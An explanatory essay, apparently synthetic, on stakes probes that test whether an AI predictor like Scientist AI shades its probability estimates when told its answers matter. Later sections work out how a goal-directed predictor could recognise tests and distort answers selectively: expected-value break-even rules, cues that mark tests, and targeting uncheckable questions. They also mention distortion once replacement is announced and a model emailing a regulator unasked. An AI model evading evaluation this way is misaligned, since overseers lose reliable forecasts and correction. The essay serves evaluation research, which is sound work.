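# Can a predictor be tested for sensitivity to stakes without knowing that it is being tested?

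## What is a stakes probe, and when should an honest predictor's answer stay the same?

A stakes probe is a test for hidden goals in a system that estimates probabilities. The tester asks for the probability of the same proposition two or more times, changing only what the query says about how the answer will be used. For example, one version might say that nobody will act on the answer, and another that a great deal depends on it. A system that reports only its best estimate should give the same number each time, under conditions that need to be stated carefully. The number may change if the system's answers depend partly on their effects. The test requires few resources and no access to the system's inner workings, and the tester doesn't need to know the right answer. Its obvious weakness is that a capable system may recognise the test, answer consistently during it, and bias its answers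 only when someone relies on them.

### The predictor and its honest answer

A predictor's only function is to take a query (a proposition and a context) and return a probability. LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit whose scientific director is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is trying to build one called Scientist AI. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives a simple example in which the predictor receives the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 and returns 0.05.

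*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) defines the predictor as a function Q(y | x) of a proposition y and a context x. The function is stateless, so its output depends only on the current query. Training pushes Q toward a Bayesian posterior. In principle, one starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to possible causal accounts of the world and favours those with short descriptions. One then reweights each account by how well it explains a fixed body of data. The resulting probability of y given x is the honest posterior, which depends on the prior and the evidence but not on what the answer will cause. Nobody can do this calculation exactly, so a trained predictor only approximates it.

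An honest answer in this sense can be wrong. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes truthfulness (saying what is true) from honesty (saying what one believes to be true), and notes that only honesty is always possible for a system with limited knowledge. If a dam's inspection records contain no trace of a cavity under the concrete, an honest predictor will give a low probability of failure, but the dam may still fail.

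Most text records what somebody said, and people say false things. Bengio and colleagues therefore use different syntax for facts and claims in the training data. Direct measurements, the outputs of executed programs and proven results enter as facts. Everything else enters as a "communication act", a record that a named source said something at a certain time and place. In one of their examples, a Flat Earth Society FAQ claims that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The training data records only that the society made the claim. The claim's truth is a hidden variable, and the predictor assigns it a probability, which is negligible in this case.

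Users then put their questions in the factual form. This matters for stakes because the right answer to a factual question, such as whether a spillway will fail, doesn't depend on the audience. What an engineer would say about the spillway may well differ between a classroom and a mayor's office, because engineers talk differently in the two places. Ordinary language models first learn to continue human text, so when asked whether the spillway will fail, they can easily output what an engineer would say instead.

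### Why anyone would look for a goal in it

Bengio and colleagues use the term "implicit agency" for goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified. They argue that a predictor made by prompting one of today's language models could have it, even if the predictor only returns numbers, because of how those models learn. Imitating human text plausibly brings in human drives, and reinforcement learning from human feedback then rewards outputs for their effect on the people who rate them.

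A forecaster who can influence events may do so to make a forecast accurate. LawZero imagines a footballer in Brazil's World Cup team who wants his forecast to come true, predicts that Brazil will lose, and throws the game. The Scientist AI design tries to remove such incentives by never rewarding the predictor in training for the effects of its deployed answers, a property called consequence invariance. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) acknowledges that the safety argument is a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. One concern that Bengio and colleagues leave unresolved is that a goal-seeking process could form inside the network's weights, give coherent explanations most of the time, and steer the outputs that matter for safety.

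The worry matters in practice because LawZero intends the predictor, among other uses, to serve as a guardrail on other AI systems. The predictor estimates the probability that a proposed action will cause harm, and an estimate that is slightly too low lets the action through.

### The probe, and a dam

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a causal test for agency. Roughly, a system is an agent if it would behave differently were its actions to have different effects. A stakes probe is a related test that is easier to run. The tester changes only what the system is told about its answer's influence, leaving the real influence the same, and checks whether the answer changes. The problem is that a statement about stakes can be false, and the system may treat it as false.

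A stakes probe could use the proposition "the spillway of dam D will fail within twelve months", where the spillway is the channel that carries surplus water past the dam. The context x holds inspection reports, seepage readings and a rainfall outlook. Each version of the query is an arm of the probe. The low-stakes arm adds that the answer will be used in a training exercise for new engineers. The high-stakes arm adds that the district will use the answer to decide whether to evacuate the town below the dam, and will evacuate if the probability is 10% or more.

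Suppose the honest posterior is 12%. An honest predictor should return 12% in both arms. If a predictor instead returns 12% for the exercise and 8% for the evacuation, the lower number keeps the town from being evacuated. The shift is a distortion if the predictor departed from its own best estimate to bring about an outcome it favours.

The tester compares the two answers with each other, not with the truth, so they don't have to wait a year to see whether the spillway holds or compute the honest posterior. Bengio and colleagues recommend similar minimal-pair tests for checking whether a predictor understands its queries. Those tests vary a question's syntax, wording or language while keeping its meaning the same. Researchers already run stakes probes on AI systems that grade other systems' outputs. For example, *Context Over Content* (2026) adds a single sentence about consequences to an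 otherwise identical prompt.

The arms have to run separately, so that the predictor answers the second with no record of the first. A stateless predictor always does this, but a chat model needs a fresh conversation for each arm. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) elicits a model's belief five times per case, in a separate context that doesn't mention actions or payoffs, and averages the five numbers. A stakes probe does mention how the answer will be used, but it needs the same repetition, or ordinary sampling variation will be mistaken for a reaction to the stakes.

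### Stakes as evidence

Write s for the stakes statement. Honest answers agree across the arms when

P(y | x, s) = P(y | x),

that is, when s carries no evidence about y beyond what x already holds. Bayes' rule shows what this demands:

P(y | x, s) = P(y | x) × P(s | x, y) / P(s | x).

The fraction equals 1 only if the statement is just as likely to turn up ahead of a failure as it is in general.

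That will often be false for real requests. Districts plan evacuations when their engineers are worried, sometimes about things that never reach the inspection report. Suppose that, for dams with records like these, the question comes with an evacuation attached in 60% of the cases where the spillway later fails and 20% of the cases where it doesn't, and as a training exercise the rest of the time. The honest answer in the evacuation arm is then 0.12 × 0.6 / (0.12 × 0.6 + 0.88 × 0.2), or about 29%. The same calculation gives about 6% in the exercise arm. The answers differ by 23 points even though the predictor has no goal.

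The tester can fix this with random assignment, by tossing a coin to choose which statement goes into the query. The statement then no longer depends on the state of the dam, and both honest answers return to 12%. But the predictor has to take the coin toss into account, and it receives only a sentence claiming that the toss happened. Under the rule that separates facts from reports, that sentence is another communication act, so an honest predictor may assign some probability to the claim being false. Even a small probability is enough to bring back a small gap between the two answers.

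| How the predictor interprets the stakes statement | Exercise arm | Evacuation arm |
|---|---|---|
| As a true description of an ordinary request | 6% | 29% |
| As the result of a coin toss | 12% | 12% |
| As a coin toss with 90% probability, otherwise an ordinary request | 11% | 13% |

The figures are invented, but the last row matters in practice. A tester who treats any gap as a sign of dishonesty will fault an honest predictor for being reasonably sceptical. The remedy also has a drawback, because mentioning a coin toss in the query more or less reveals that it is part of an experiment.

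### When the answer changes the outcome

Evacuating a town does not affect the spillway above it, but other uses of the forecast do. If the district lowers the reservoir after an alarming forecast, the load on the spillway drops, and the forecast has changed the event it predicted. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) trace this problem through several disciplines in *The Scientist AI*. Sociologists call it the self-fulfilling prophecy, economists call it reflexivity or, in macroeconomics, the Lucas critique, and machine-learning researchers call it performative prediction.

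Bengio and colleagues handle it with a consistency condition on any number that the system releases:

q = Q(y | x, do(deployed answer = q)).

In words, the released number q must still be the predictor's estimate after the predictor accounts for the effects of releasing q. A number that satisfies this condition is called a fixed point. The "do" is standard notation in causal modelling for an intervention. It means that the released number is set from outside, so it can affect what happens next but isn't evidence about what was already true.

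Suppose the operator lowers the reservoir in proportion to the forecast, and each percentage point in the released forecast reduces the chance of failure by half a point from an initial 12%. Releasing a forecast of 12% would reduce the chance to 6%, so that forecast would be wrong. Releasing 8% would reduce it by four points to 8%, which matches the forecast. An honest system would therefore give 12% for the training exercise and 8% for the reservoir decision, the same two answers that looked like a distortion when only the evacuation was at stake.

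Some cases have no fixed point, and others have more than one. Suppose the operator lowers the reservoir all the way if the forecast reaches 10% and otherwise leaves it alone, and that lowering it cuts the chance of failure to 3%. Any forecast of 10% or more is then too high and any lower forecast is too low, so there is no fixed point. Suppose instead that a forecast of 10% or more scares off the repair contractor, and that the chance of failure is 5% with the repairs and 20% without them. Forecasts of 5% and 20% would then both be accurate if released.

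In the Scientist AI design, the scaffold, which is the ordinary code around the predictor, makes these choices using explicit, audited criteria. It may prefer the fixed point with the lower predicted harm, or, if there is no fixed point, release a number that comes close to satisfying the condition. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest another rule, picking the prediction that commits least about the future. The criteria need auditing because they can affect what people do. In the case with no fixed point, the number with the smallest mismatch is just under the threshold, at about 9.9% against a true chance of 12%, and releasing it would leave the reservoir full. To a tester who saw only the output, the scaffold's minimising of the mismatch would look exactly like a predictor shading its answer to prevent action.

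Rewarding accuracy does not solve the problem. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study forecasters whose reports influence the outcome. A proper scoring rule is a formula that makes honest reporting the best policy when forecasts have no influence. They show that when forecasts do have influence, the report with the best expected score generally does not match the forecaster's beliefs. In the proportional reservoir, for example, the best report under the common squared-error score is 18.5%, because a forecast that high lowers the real chance of failure to below 3% and makes the outcome easier to predict. They can design scores whose best reports come arbitrarily close to a fixed point for yes-or-no questions with bounded influence, but they prove that this is impossible for questions with more than two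 outcomes. So a predictor trained on the outcomes of its own released forecasts might react to stakes simply because doing so improves its score, without any further aim.

The tester's simplest precaution is to choose a use for the answer that cannot affect whether the proposition is true, just as the evacuation cannot affect the spillway. Another is to ask about something already settled, such as whether there is a cavity under the spillway today. In the framework of Bengio and colleagues, intervening on a deployed answer may change estimates about the future but must not change estimates about the past. A third is to write the counterfactual into both arms and ask how likely failure would be if the system released no answer. In theory, this restores the 12%, but Fornasiere and colleagues concede that getting accurate answers to counterfactuals about a system's own output remains an open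 problem.

### When something other than the predictor reacts

People rarely see a predictor's raw output. In the Scientist AI design, the output first passes through a guardrail that is deliberately sensitive to consequences. The guardrail compares the estimated probability of a designated harm if the system releases the answer with the probability if it withholds the answer. If releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), by at least a set threshold, the system returns "noprediction" instead of a number. Suppose the designated harm is deaths in a disorderly evacuation, with an estimated probability of 2% if the system releases the forecast and 0.5% if it does not. The log-odds increase by about 1.4, so with a threshold of 1, the system returns "noprediction" in the evacuation arm and 12% in the exercise arm, even though the predictor produced the same estimate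 in both.

Stakes can also change a recommendation by moving the decision threshold, even when the predicted probability stays the same. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* includes a decision problem in which acting has a known cost and averts a larger loss, so acting is worthwhile once the probability of the loss reaches the ratio of the cost to the loss. If an evacuation costs 100 units and averts a loss of 1,000, the district should evacuate at 10%. If the loss is only 500, it should evacuate at 20%. At a probability of 12%, a sensible decision rule therefore recommends evacuating in the first case and staying in the second. A tester who records only recommendations can't tell whether the stakes changed the predictor's probability or just the threshold.

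A difference between arms does not prove that the predictor has a goal. It is stronger evidence of one if the tester has randomised the stakes statement, chosen a use that cannot affect the outcome, and read the number before any guardrail or threshold has acted on it. But a predictor built on a language model may still be imitating the caution with which people talk to mayors, or reacting to a change of wording, so a difference on one dam is weak evidence. Bengio and colleagues say that intention can be recognised in behaviour that reliably produces an outcome that unaimed behaviour would almost never reach. By that standard, the tester should look for a long run of shifts, over many propositions, that all push the same way.

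Finding no difference between the arms doesn't prove that the predictor has no goal. Fornasiere and colleagues count a classifier as having a preference if its training artificially places double weight on one class. If the dam predictor is trained this way, with double weight on failures, it will tend to answer about 21% where the honest posterior is 12%. It will do so in both the exercise arm and the evacuation arm, so the probe will find no difference.

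People worry that a predictor could instead pass by recognising the probe. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that the most advanced systems now detect when they are being tested and behave differently to pass. A predictor that recognised the two dam queries as a probe could return 12% to both, then return 8% when the district asks for a real forecast.

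## How could a predictor with goals pass the probe and still distort its answers in real use?

A predictor that passes the dam probe and then misleads the district is distorting selectively. This requires four things:

- The predictor favours some outcome, such as the town staying where it is.
- It models its own situation, in which people act on some of its answers and only check others.
- It can estimate whether a particular query is real.
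- Its answer depends on that estimate.

If one of these conditions is missing, the predictor may still be biased, but it would pass the probe and then distort its answers in real use only by accident. The harms that Bengio and colleagues want their safety argument to cover include this pattern, in which a system behaves safely during monitored evaluations and differently in deployment. They and their critics disagree about whether a predictor like theirs could meet the conditions.

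Words like "favours" are shorthand here, since a trained predictor is a fixed function from queries to numbers and doesn't have to deliberate. The question is whether training could produce a function whose outputs depend on their effects the way a schemer's would.

### What the conditions demand of a stateless predictor

A predictor with no memory between queries could still have a goal, because its weights carry over from one query to the next and could encode a preference. A chess program that chooses each move from the current position alone has no record of earlier moves, yet it plays to win every time. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposed the Scientist AI, argues that pursuing a goal requires a persistent state, because the system has to keep track of which goal it has. The weights could serve as that state. As Bengio and colleagues define it, a stateless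 predictor lacks only a writable memory that carries over between queries, and they describe statelessness only as a further mitigation against strategies that need such memory.

Statelessness rules out some useful strategies. A stateless predictor can't count the probes it has received this week, or notice that its last distorted answer led to an inquiry. It has to work out each distortion again from the current query. However, that query can include some information about earlier ones. In the Scientist AI design, the context for the guardrail's harm estimates may include past deployment queries.

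A predictor with no sinister goal could still distort its answers. Bengio's talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (2025) describes a predictor whose training rewards low prediction error after deployment. It could bias its answers so that engineers give it more computing power, which would improve its later predictions. Bengio therefore wants training to exclude anticipated interaction with the world as well as actual interaction.

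A predictor that returns only a single number has little room to influence decisions, and it can hide selective distortion most easily in borderline cases. Shifting the answer from 12% to 8% matters only because the district evacuates at 10%. If the honest posterior were 60%, the predictor would have to understate the risk by more than fifty points to prevent an evacuation, and an engineer who had read the inspection reports would probably object.

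The least controversial condition is that the predictor can estimate whether a query is real, meaning that someone will act on the answer. A system built to estimate probabilities from context should be good at estimating this one too. It only needs the query to contain some cue, such as a phrase that testers use and districts don't.

The last condition is that this estimate affects the reported number. An honest predictor's number shouldn't depend on the estimate, except where the request is evidence about the dam. The Scientist AI's training is designed never to reward this dependence. But if a predictor already favours an outcome and has the estimate, the dependence is a small further step, because using the estimate would promote that outcome better than ignoring it. So the four conditions aren't independent, and most of the disagreement is about the first two.

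### Can a predictor know its own situation?

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes the Scientist AI as having "no built-in situational awareness and no persistent goals". Situational awareness is a system's knowledge of what it is and the circumstances it operates in. According to the paper, it often arises when a system can observe its place in the world, has a persistent state that keeps it directed at its goals, and has enough short-term memory to reason about both. A predictor that only answers questions lacks most of this. But the paper adds that the system could gain situational awareness if a user builds a loop that repeatedly asks the predictor what an agent would do, carries out the answers, and feeds it new observations.

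On LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, one commenter called the claim in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* "a stretch", arguing that a powerful system that generates hypotheses about the world will probably generate some about itself. It might have indexical uncertainty, meaning that it knows a certain predictor exists but not that it is that predictor. The commenter also thinks that something equivalent to persistent goals could arise wherever the system's model of the world fails to match reality, even if it has no hidden goal and never makes an inaccurate prediction. Another critique, *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, lists an AI that can predict the world but can't model itself among Bengio's "philosophically difficult claims".

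*The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* suggests a position in between. It describes a question-answering system that reasons about itself in the same way, and for the same reason, as about anything else. In its example, the system has invented a cure for cancer and can read the internet. The newspapers are full of stories about a famous oracle running on a supercomputer in Mexico, so the system can learn a lot about that oracle by reading them.

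The 2026 version of the Scientist AI makes the dispute easier to settle. Bengio and colleagues require the predictor to answer questions about its own released outputs, such as how likely the spillway is to fail if the system answers this same question with 8%. They suggest building small artificial cases in which a released forecast changes the event it predicts, and adding the results to the training data. To answer such questions well, the predictor has to learn that a forecasting system exists, that people read its forecasts, and how they respond.

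It might still not know that it is that system. But I don't think selective distortion needs this step, and

 the reason is that a query's text already identifies its answer. "Will anyone act on the answer to a query worded like this?" is an ordinary question about the world, and the predictor can estimate it without any concept of itself. For the 2026 design at least, the critics seem to be right that the predictor could know enough about its situation.

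A predictor can recognise a test without having the goal of passing it. An honest predictor could be 99% sure that a query is a probe and still return its actual estimate of 12%. The case for the Scientist AI therefore depends mainly on the claim that training won't produce a predictor that favours some outcomes over others.

### Why such a predictor might be unlikely

Fornasiere and colleagues argue that training is unlikely to produce a predictor with goals. The network starts with random weights, which are very unlikely to contain a coherent goal. The target of training is a disinterested estimate of what is true, and the training signal depends only on the accuracy of the answer to the current query. Bengio adds that goal-directed predictors occupy an exponentially small part of the space of possible predictors, so training is unlikely to produce one by chance. A reply in the LessWrong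 discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* treats the danger as a matter of degree, with systems trained on the outcomes they cause over long periods at one end and systems trained only on their outputs at the other.

Fornasiere and colleagues concede that a predictor that understands the effects of its own estimates may still have an incentive to make those estimates come true. The argument also applies only to a predictor trained from scratch. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes, as a short-term plan, building a guardrail by fine-tuning an existing frontier model, with weaker expected safety assurances. Such a guardrail could inherit the original model's implicit goals because it doesn't start from random weights, so selective distortion is a more immediate concern for predictors of this kind.

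### When distortion pays

Suppose that a predictor does meet all four conditions. Let r be its credence that the current query is real, G its gain from distorting a real answer, and L its loss if a tester catches it distorting in a probe. Compared with answering honestly, distorting brings an expected gain of rG and an expected loss of (1 − r)L. The predictor distorts when

rG > (1 − r)L, that is, when r > L / (L + G).

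Equivalently, the odds that the query is real, r / (1 − r), must exceed L / G.

Suppose one query in ten is a probe, and the predictor loses 99 times as much by getting caught as it gains from a successful distortion. Distortion is then worthwhile only when the odds that a query is real exceed 99 to 1. Without any cue, the odds are 9 to 1, so the predictor answers every query honestly. By Bayes' rule, a cue multiplies the odds by the ratio of its probability in real use to its probability in a probe. The predictor will therefore distort its answer if it sees a cue that is more than 11 times as likely in real use. Several weak cues can combine to have the same effect. Three independent cues, each 2.3 times as likely in real use, multiply the odds by about 12.

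The table shows how many times likelier in real use a cue must be for the predictor to break even.

| Share of queries that are probes | L = 9G | L = 99G | L = 999G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | No cue needed | Breaks even without a cue | About 10 |
| 1 in 10 | Breaks even without a cue | 11 | 111 |
| 1 in 2 | 9 | 99 | 999 |

The predictor only needs to recognize some real queries as real. Suppose a certain cue appears in 1% of real queries and never in probes. Using that cue to tell real queries from probes would work barely better than guessing, but the predictor could distort its answers to that 1% with no risk of being caught by a probe.

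A predictor without memory can still lose influence, because a tester who catches it will withdraw or retrain it, and its later answers will no longer serve the outcome it favours. L therefore matters only to a predictor whose goal extends beyond the current query. A predictor whose only goal was for one town to stay put during one evacuation decision would have an L of zero, and would distort its answer whenever there was any chance that the query was real. A stakes probe would catch this predictor easily, because it would gain nothing by distorting its answers in the exercise arm.

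The chance of detection also matters. Honest answers can differ slightly between arms, so testers have to tolerate small gaps. Lowering an estimate from 10.5% to 9.5% would prevent the evacuation and might stay within that tolerance. If testers notice only one distortion in eleven, the expected loss per distorted probe falls from 99G to 9G. The break-even odds are then 9 to 1, the same as the predictor's starting odds, so the slightest cue that a case is real is enough to make distortion worthwhile.

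G also varies between queries. If one evacuation matters twenty times as much to the predictor as an ordinary query, and L stays the same, the break-even odds for that query fall from 99:1 to about 5:1. The predictor would then distort its answer without any cue. It would also distort its answer in a probe that convincingly described the same evacuation, which gives the tester a chance to catch it.

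### Four ways a probe can turn out

A predictor with goals can respond to the dam probe in four ways. In the table, the honest posterior is 12% and the predictor wants to prevent an evacuation.

| Predictor | Exercise arm | Evacuation arm | Real forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises the probe | 12% | 12% | 8% |
| Is deterred | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Is fooled | 12% | 8% | 8% |
| Distorts both arms equally | 8% | 8% | 8% |

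Only the fooled predictor gives different answers in the two arms. It takes the evacuation arm for a real request and lowers its estimate, but has no reason to lower it for the exercise. The predictor that recognises the probe and the one that is deterred both give the same answers as an honest predictor. Of these two, only the one that recognises the probe will mislead the district in real use.

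The predictor might distort its answers equally in both arms because it doubts the exercise statement and suspects that somebody will use the answer anyway. It might also distort them out of a fixed habit, whatever the stakes statement says. The LessWrong commenter on *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* raises the related possibility that a predictor could choose among several world models that all fit the data, each giving entirely consistent answers to every question. The commenter argues that if the predictor were intelligent enough, people couldn't tell whether it was making such a choice. To find a distortion that both arms share, the tester would need outside evidence, such as whether about 8 or about 12 of every 100 spillways rated at 8% later fail.

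If the testers remove every cue that distinguishes probes from real queries, the predictor can no longer treat the two differently. When the odds that a query is real are below L / G, it is deterred from distorting and answers honestly everywhere. When they are above L / G, it distorts its answers both in real use and in the evacuation arm, so the tester can see the gap between the arms. The tester still can't detect a predictor that distorts both arms equally, or the goal of one that is deterred.

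### Deterring and detecting

A tester may want honest answers or may want to find out whether the predictor has a goal, and these aims can conflict. Suppose there are no cues and L = 19G, so the predictor distorts its answers when the odds of a real query exceed 19 to 1. If it believes that one query in ten is a probe, the odds are 9 to 1 and it stays honest. The district gets good forecasts, but the tester learns nothing about the goal. If it believes that one query in fifty is a probe, the odds are 49 to 1 and it distorts its answers whenever the stakes seem real. A probe can then catch it, but if one query in fifty really is a probe, the predictor will answer an average of 49 real queries before the first probe, and some of those answers may do harm.

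Deterrence depends on the rate of testing that the predictor expects. Its weights stay fixed after training, so it can't learn that the rate has changed unless a query contains some sign of it. A tester could therefore probe half of all queries while the predictor still expects one in fifty. The predictor would then distort its answers as before, and the tester would usually catch it within a few queries. The tester could lose this advantage after the next training run if the new data described the testing programme.

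Deterrence also lasts only as long as the predictor has something to lose. If it learns from a query that the district will replace the system next week, it has much less to lose by getting caught. L / G may then fall below the odds that the query is real, and a predictor that has answered honestly for years could return 8%.

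## What in a query could reveal that it is a test?

The dam probe would be easy to recognise as a test. Its evacuation arm states that the district will evacuate if the probability is 10% or more, and engineers who want a forecast rarely explain their decision rule to the forecaster. That statement is a cue, which is any feature of a query that is more or less common in tests than in real use. The tester can edit out cues that come from how the query is written, but can only remove cues that belong to the question itself by asking about something else.

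Deleting suspicious phrases from the probes is not enough, because a predictor deterred by the risk of getting caught will distort its answer only when something marks the query as real. If the district's queries always carry a job number and the probes never do, the predictor can use the job number to tell them apart. The tester therefore has to add the marks of real use to the probes, or change the real queries so that they look like probes.

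### Wording

Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six fairly small language models to classify prompts as tests or real requests and to give their reasons. Another model sorted the reasons into four kinds: the format of the task, artificial details such as mock websites, memories of a published benchmark, and reasoning about why anyone would ask. A dam called "D" is an artificial detail. Format and artificial details made up over 90% of the reasons in models with fewer than 5 billion parameters. In the largest models, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, they made up about 60%, and the other two kinds rose to about 35%.

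A model's stated reasons may not match what it computes, but a second measurement supported the same conclusion. The 5% of tokens (words or parts of words) that mattered most carried about 70% of the signal in a small model and about 45% in a larger one from the same family. A tester can therefore disguise a query from a small model by changing a few words, but a larger model relies more on the rest of the text. When Singh and Chaudhary had another model rewrite prompts that looked like tests, the rewriting alone changed the classification about 48% of the time.

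Testers also tend to write in a recognizable style. According to *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), text in the style of AI researchers raised the rate at which models judged that they were in an evaluation by 13% to 27%. Adding a line to state that the request is genuine does little to hide a test. Models told they were in real use still judged that they were in an evaluation 15% to 55% of the time.

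If a language model writes the inspection reports, its style becomes a cue. In *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), six models judged real conversations that the same six models had produced. Which model had produced a conversation explained 11.25% of the variation in how much it looked like a test, mostly because of style rather than subject. The effect remained when the judging model regenerated up to nine of the final messages. Using reports from real dams and writing only the stakes sentence is safer.

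A stateless predictor processes each query separately, so it can't detect that the tester has used the same paragraph in queries about two hundred dams. It may still recognise the paragraph if an earlier version appeared in its training data, which is a reason to keep templates unpublished.

The stakes sentence has to stay, because the probe tests how the predictor responds to it. But the district could put every real request through a form that asks how the answer will be used, which would make stakes sentences ordinary in real use too. The drawback is that real stakes sentences carry evidence about dams, which is why the honest answers in the earlier example differed, at 6% and 29%.

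### Grave and tidy consequences

Most queries to most AI systems involve nothing as grave as an evacuation. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, separate cues in the environment, such as an implausible user, from cues in the task. They built a simulated coding assistant at the UK's AI Security Institute and gave it both ordinary jobs and jobs that offered a chance to sabotage safety research. Models could barely tell the ordinary simulated jobs from real ones, but they still picked out the sabotage scenarios, often because the stakes were high.

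Souly and colleagues think that grave tasks may unavoidably arouse suspicion, since people don't yet give models many of them in real use. They add that if tests and real use had the same mix of tasks, a grave task would be equally suspicious in both. How strongly a grave task suggests a test therefore depends on the predictor's ordinary work. A query about an evacuation would stand out to a general chatbot but would be routine for a predictor that a dam authority consults about evacuations every week.

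Toning down the consequences in a query weakens the probe. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, had an AI tester draft each step of a simulated scenario, get criticism from a copy of the model under test, and revise the step to look more like real use. The scenarios became more realistic but drifted from their purpose. In tests of GPT-5.5, a score for how well the test followed its instructions fell from 0.88 to 0.73. In the original scenarios, GPT-5.5 sometimes took drastic, unrequested actions, such as emailing a regulator. The realistic versions never created the situation that triggered those actions, so the actions no longer appeared. Similarly, a dam query with the line "the duty officer will look at the number" sounds natural but gives the predictor much less reason to distort its answer.

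A query's tidiness can also reveal that it is a test. In the dam probe, a single threshold settles the decision, and the evidence puts the risk just above it. Testers choose close calls because a small distortion can change the decision, but close calls are rare in ordinary work. If only one real query in twenty is that close, a tester who matches real use has to run about twenty pairs to get one useful pair.

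To find out whether a probe's seriousness reveals that it is a test, the tester has to compare it with real queries that are equally serious. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) takes a similar precaution. Of the 30 real sessions it uses for comparison, 10 contain misbehaviour by the AI, so misbehaviour alone doesn't mark a session as a test.

### Missing or mismatched context

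In the Scientist AI design, every record of a claim comes with its source, venue and date. An inspection report with no inspector or date would therefore be unusual input for the predictor, as would many raw pressure readings in a request from a mayor's office. Leaving out background can also suggest a test. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, models with no background instructions suspected an evaluation at least about as often as models told they were in real use.

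A tester can supply most of this by copying real records, though copying has limits. Ahlqvist and colleagues started simulations from the first message of each of 50 real coding sessions, then asked models whether the simulation or the original session looked more real. With the best single technique, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 chose the simulation less than 20% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they couldn't tell the two apart. But the tester's AI had to invent everything after the first message in those simulations. A dam query is a single message with nothing after it to simulate, so a copy should come closer to the original.

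Earlier queries can also be a cue, because Bengio and colleagues allow the context for safety checks to include a query history. If that history contains the exercise arm when the tester submits the evacuation arm, the predictor's input will include two identical dams with different stakes. The tester can clear the history, but an empty history is a cue if real queries always have a full one, so the tester has to keep a separate, realistic history for each arm. The tester may be unable to forge some context, such as a valid digital signature from the district.

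### Dates

Suppose a tester takes a real inspection file from March 2024 and asks whether the spillway will fail within twelve months. If the predictor's training data run to the end of 2025, they may well include the fact that the spillway held. An honest predictor will then answer close to 0% in both arms, so the probe can't detect sensitivity to stakes. The date also strongly suggests a test, because nobody planning an evacuation would ask about a period that ended before the predictor was trained.

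The tester might reveal the test by asking for the probability "given only what was known in March 2024". Officials deciding whether to evacuate don't ask such questions, though accident investigators do.

If the twelve months ended after the predictor's training cutoff, its training data can't include the outcome, but the tester may know it. The tester then has to date the query before the outcome and keep anything after that date out of the file. A reference to a safety standard revised after that date would reveal that someone assembled the file later.

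A stakes probe can avoid all this because the tester doesn't need to know the outcome. The tester can use this month's inspection file and ask about the next twelve months. A test that scores forecasts against what happened must either use old questions, whose dates can reveal the test, or wait for the outcomes.

### Will anyone learn the truth?

The predictor could estimate whether anyone will ever learn the truth, rather than whether the query is a test. It would then distort its answer only when no one is likely to find out.

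A forecast of whether the spillway will fail within a year can be checked when the year ends, but nobody now at the district will be there to check a forecast for the next eighty years. If the operator lowers the reservoir, no one will find out whether the spillway would have failed with the reservoir full. No one may ever be able to confirm whether the last inspector believed his own report. Bengio and colleagues class beliefs and intentions as unobservable, so one can only infer their probability. They also note that some facts are observable in principle but never observed, which at the dam would include the seepage on a night when nobody read the gauge.

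Whether a proposition can be checked doesn't depend on who asks about it, so disguising the test doesn't help here. Suppose a tester scores answers against known outcomes and sends queries that look exactly like the district's. If the tester leaves out questions with no known answer, the predictor can treat every such question as real. If the tester includes them to preserve the disguise, it can't score the answers. In either case, the predictor can distort its answers to these questions and still have a flawless record on all the others.

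The earlier break-even rule, in which r is the predictor's credence that the query is real, G its gain and L its loss if caught, shows how much room this leaves. Let t be the chance that a tester who asks this kind of question knows the answer. Leaving aside discovery in real use, distortion pays when

rG > (1 − r)tL.

If one query in ten is a test and L = 99G, distortion benefits the predictor when t is below 1/11. A question that testers can seldom score is enough, even without any sign that the query is real.

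Knowing the outcome isn't always enough to catch a distortion, since a single spillway failure is consistent with a forecast of either 8% or 12%. A tester needs about 400 independent forecasts with known outcomes to have an 80% chance of detecting, at the 5% significance level, that failures forecast at 8% happen 12% of the time. The tester may never get that many if the predictor distorts only its forecasts about a rare type of dam.

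Souly and colleagues found no sabotage in the four models they tested, but they warn that their tests could miss a model that sabotages research only when it is highly confident that nobody would catch it.

A tester can vary whether an answer can be checked independently of whether the query is presented as a test. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) adds different notes to otherwise identical prompts. One note tells the model that the service logs responses for quality and product improvement, without mentioning a test, while another announces a scored safety evaluation. A tester could adapt this to the dam by telling the predictor in one arm that a crew will drill into the foundation next month and in the other that nobody will, then asking in both whether there is a cavity. As with stakes statements, the tester would have to choose the arm at random, because a decision to drill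 normally suggests that somebody is worried.

It also helps if the testers know the answer to a question that the predictor thinks nobody can check. If the district has surveyed some foundations with radar and kept the results out of the records, a question about a cavity looks uncheckable to the predictor, but the district can check the answer. This works only if the surveys stay secret and cost little enough to cover a fair share of dams.

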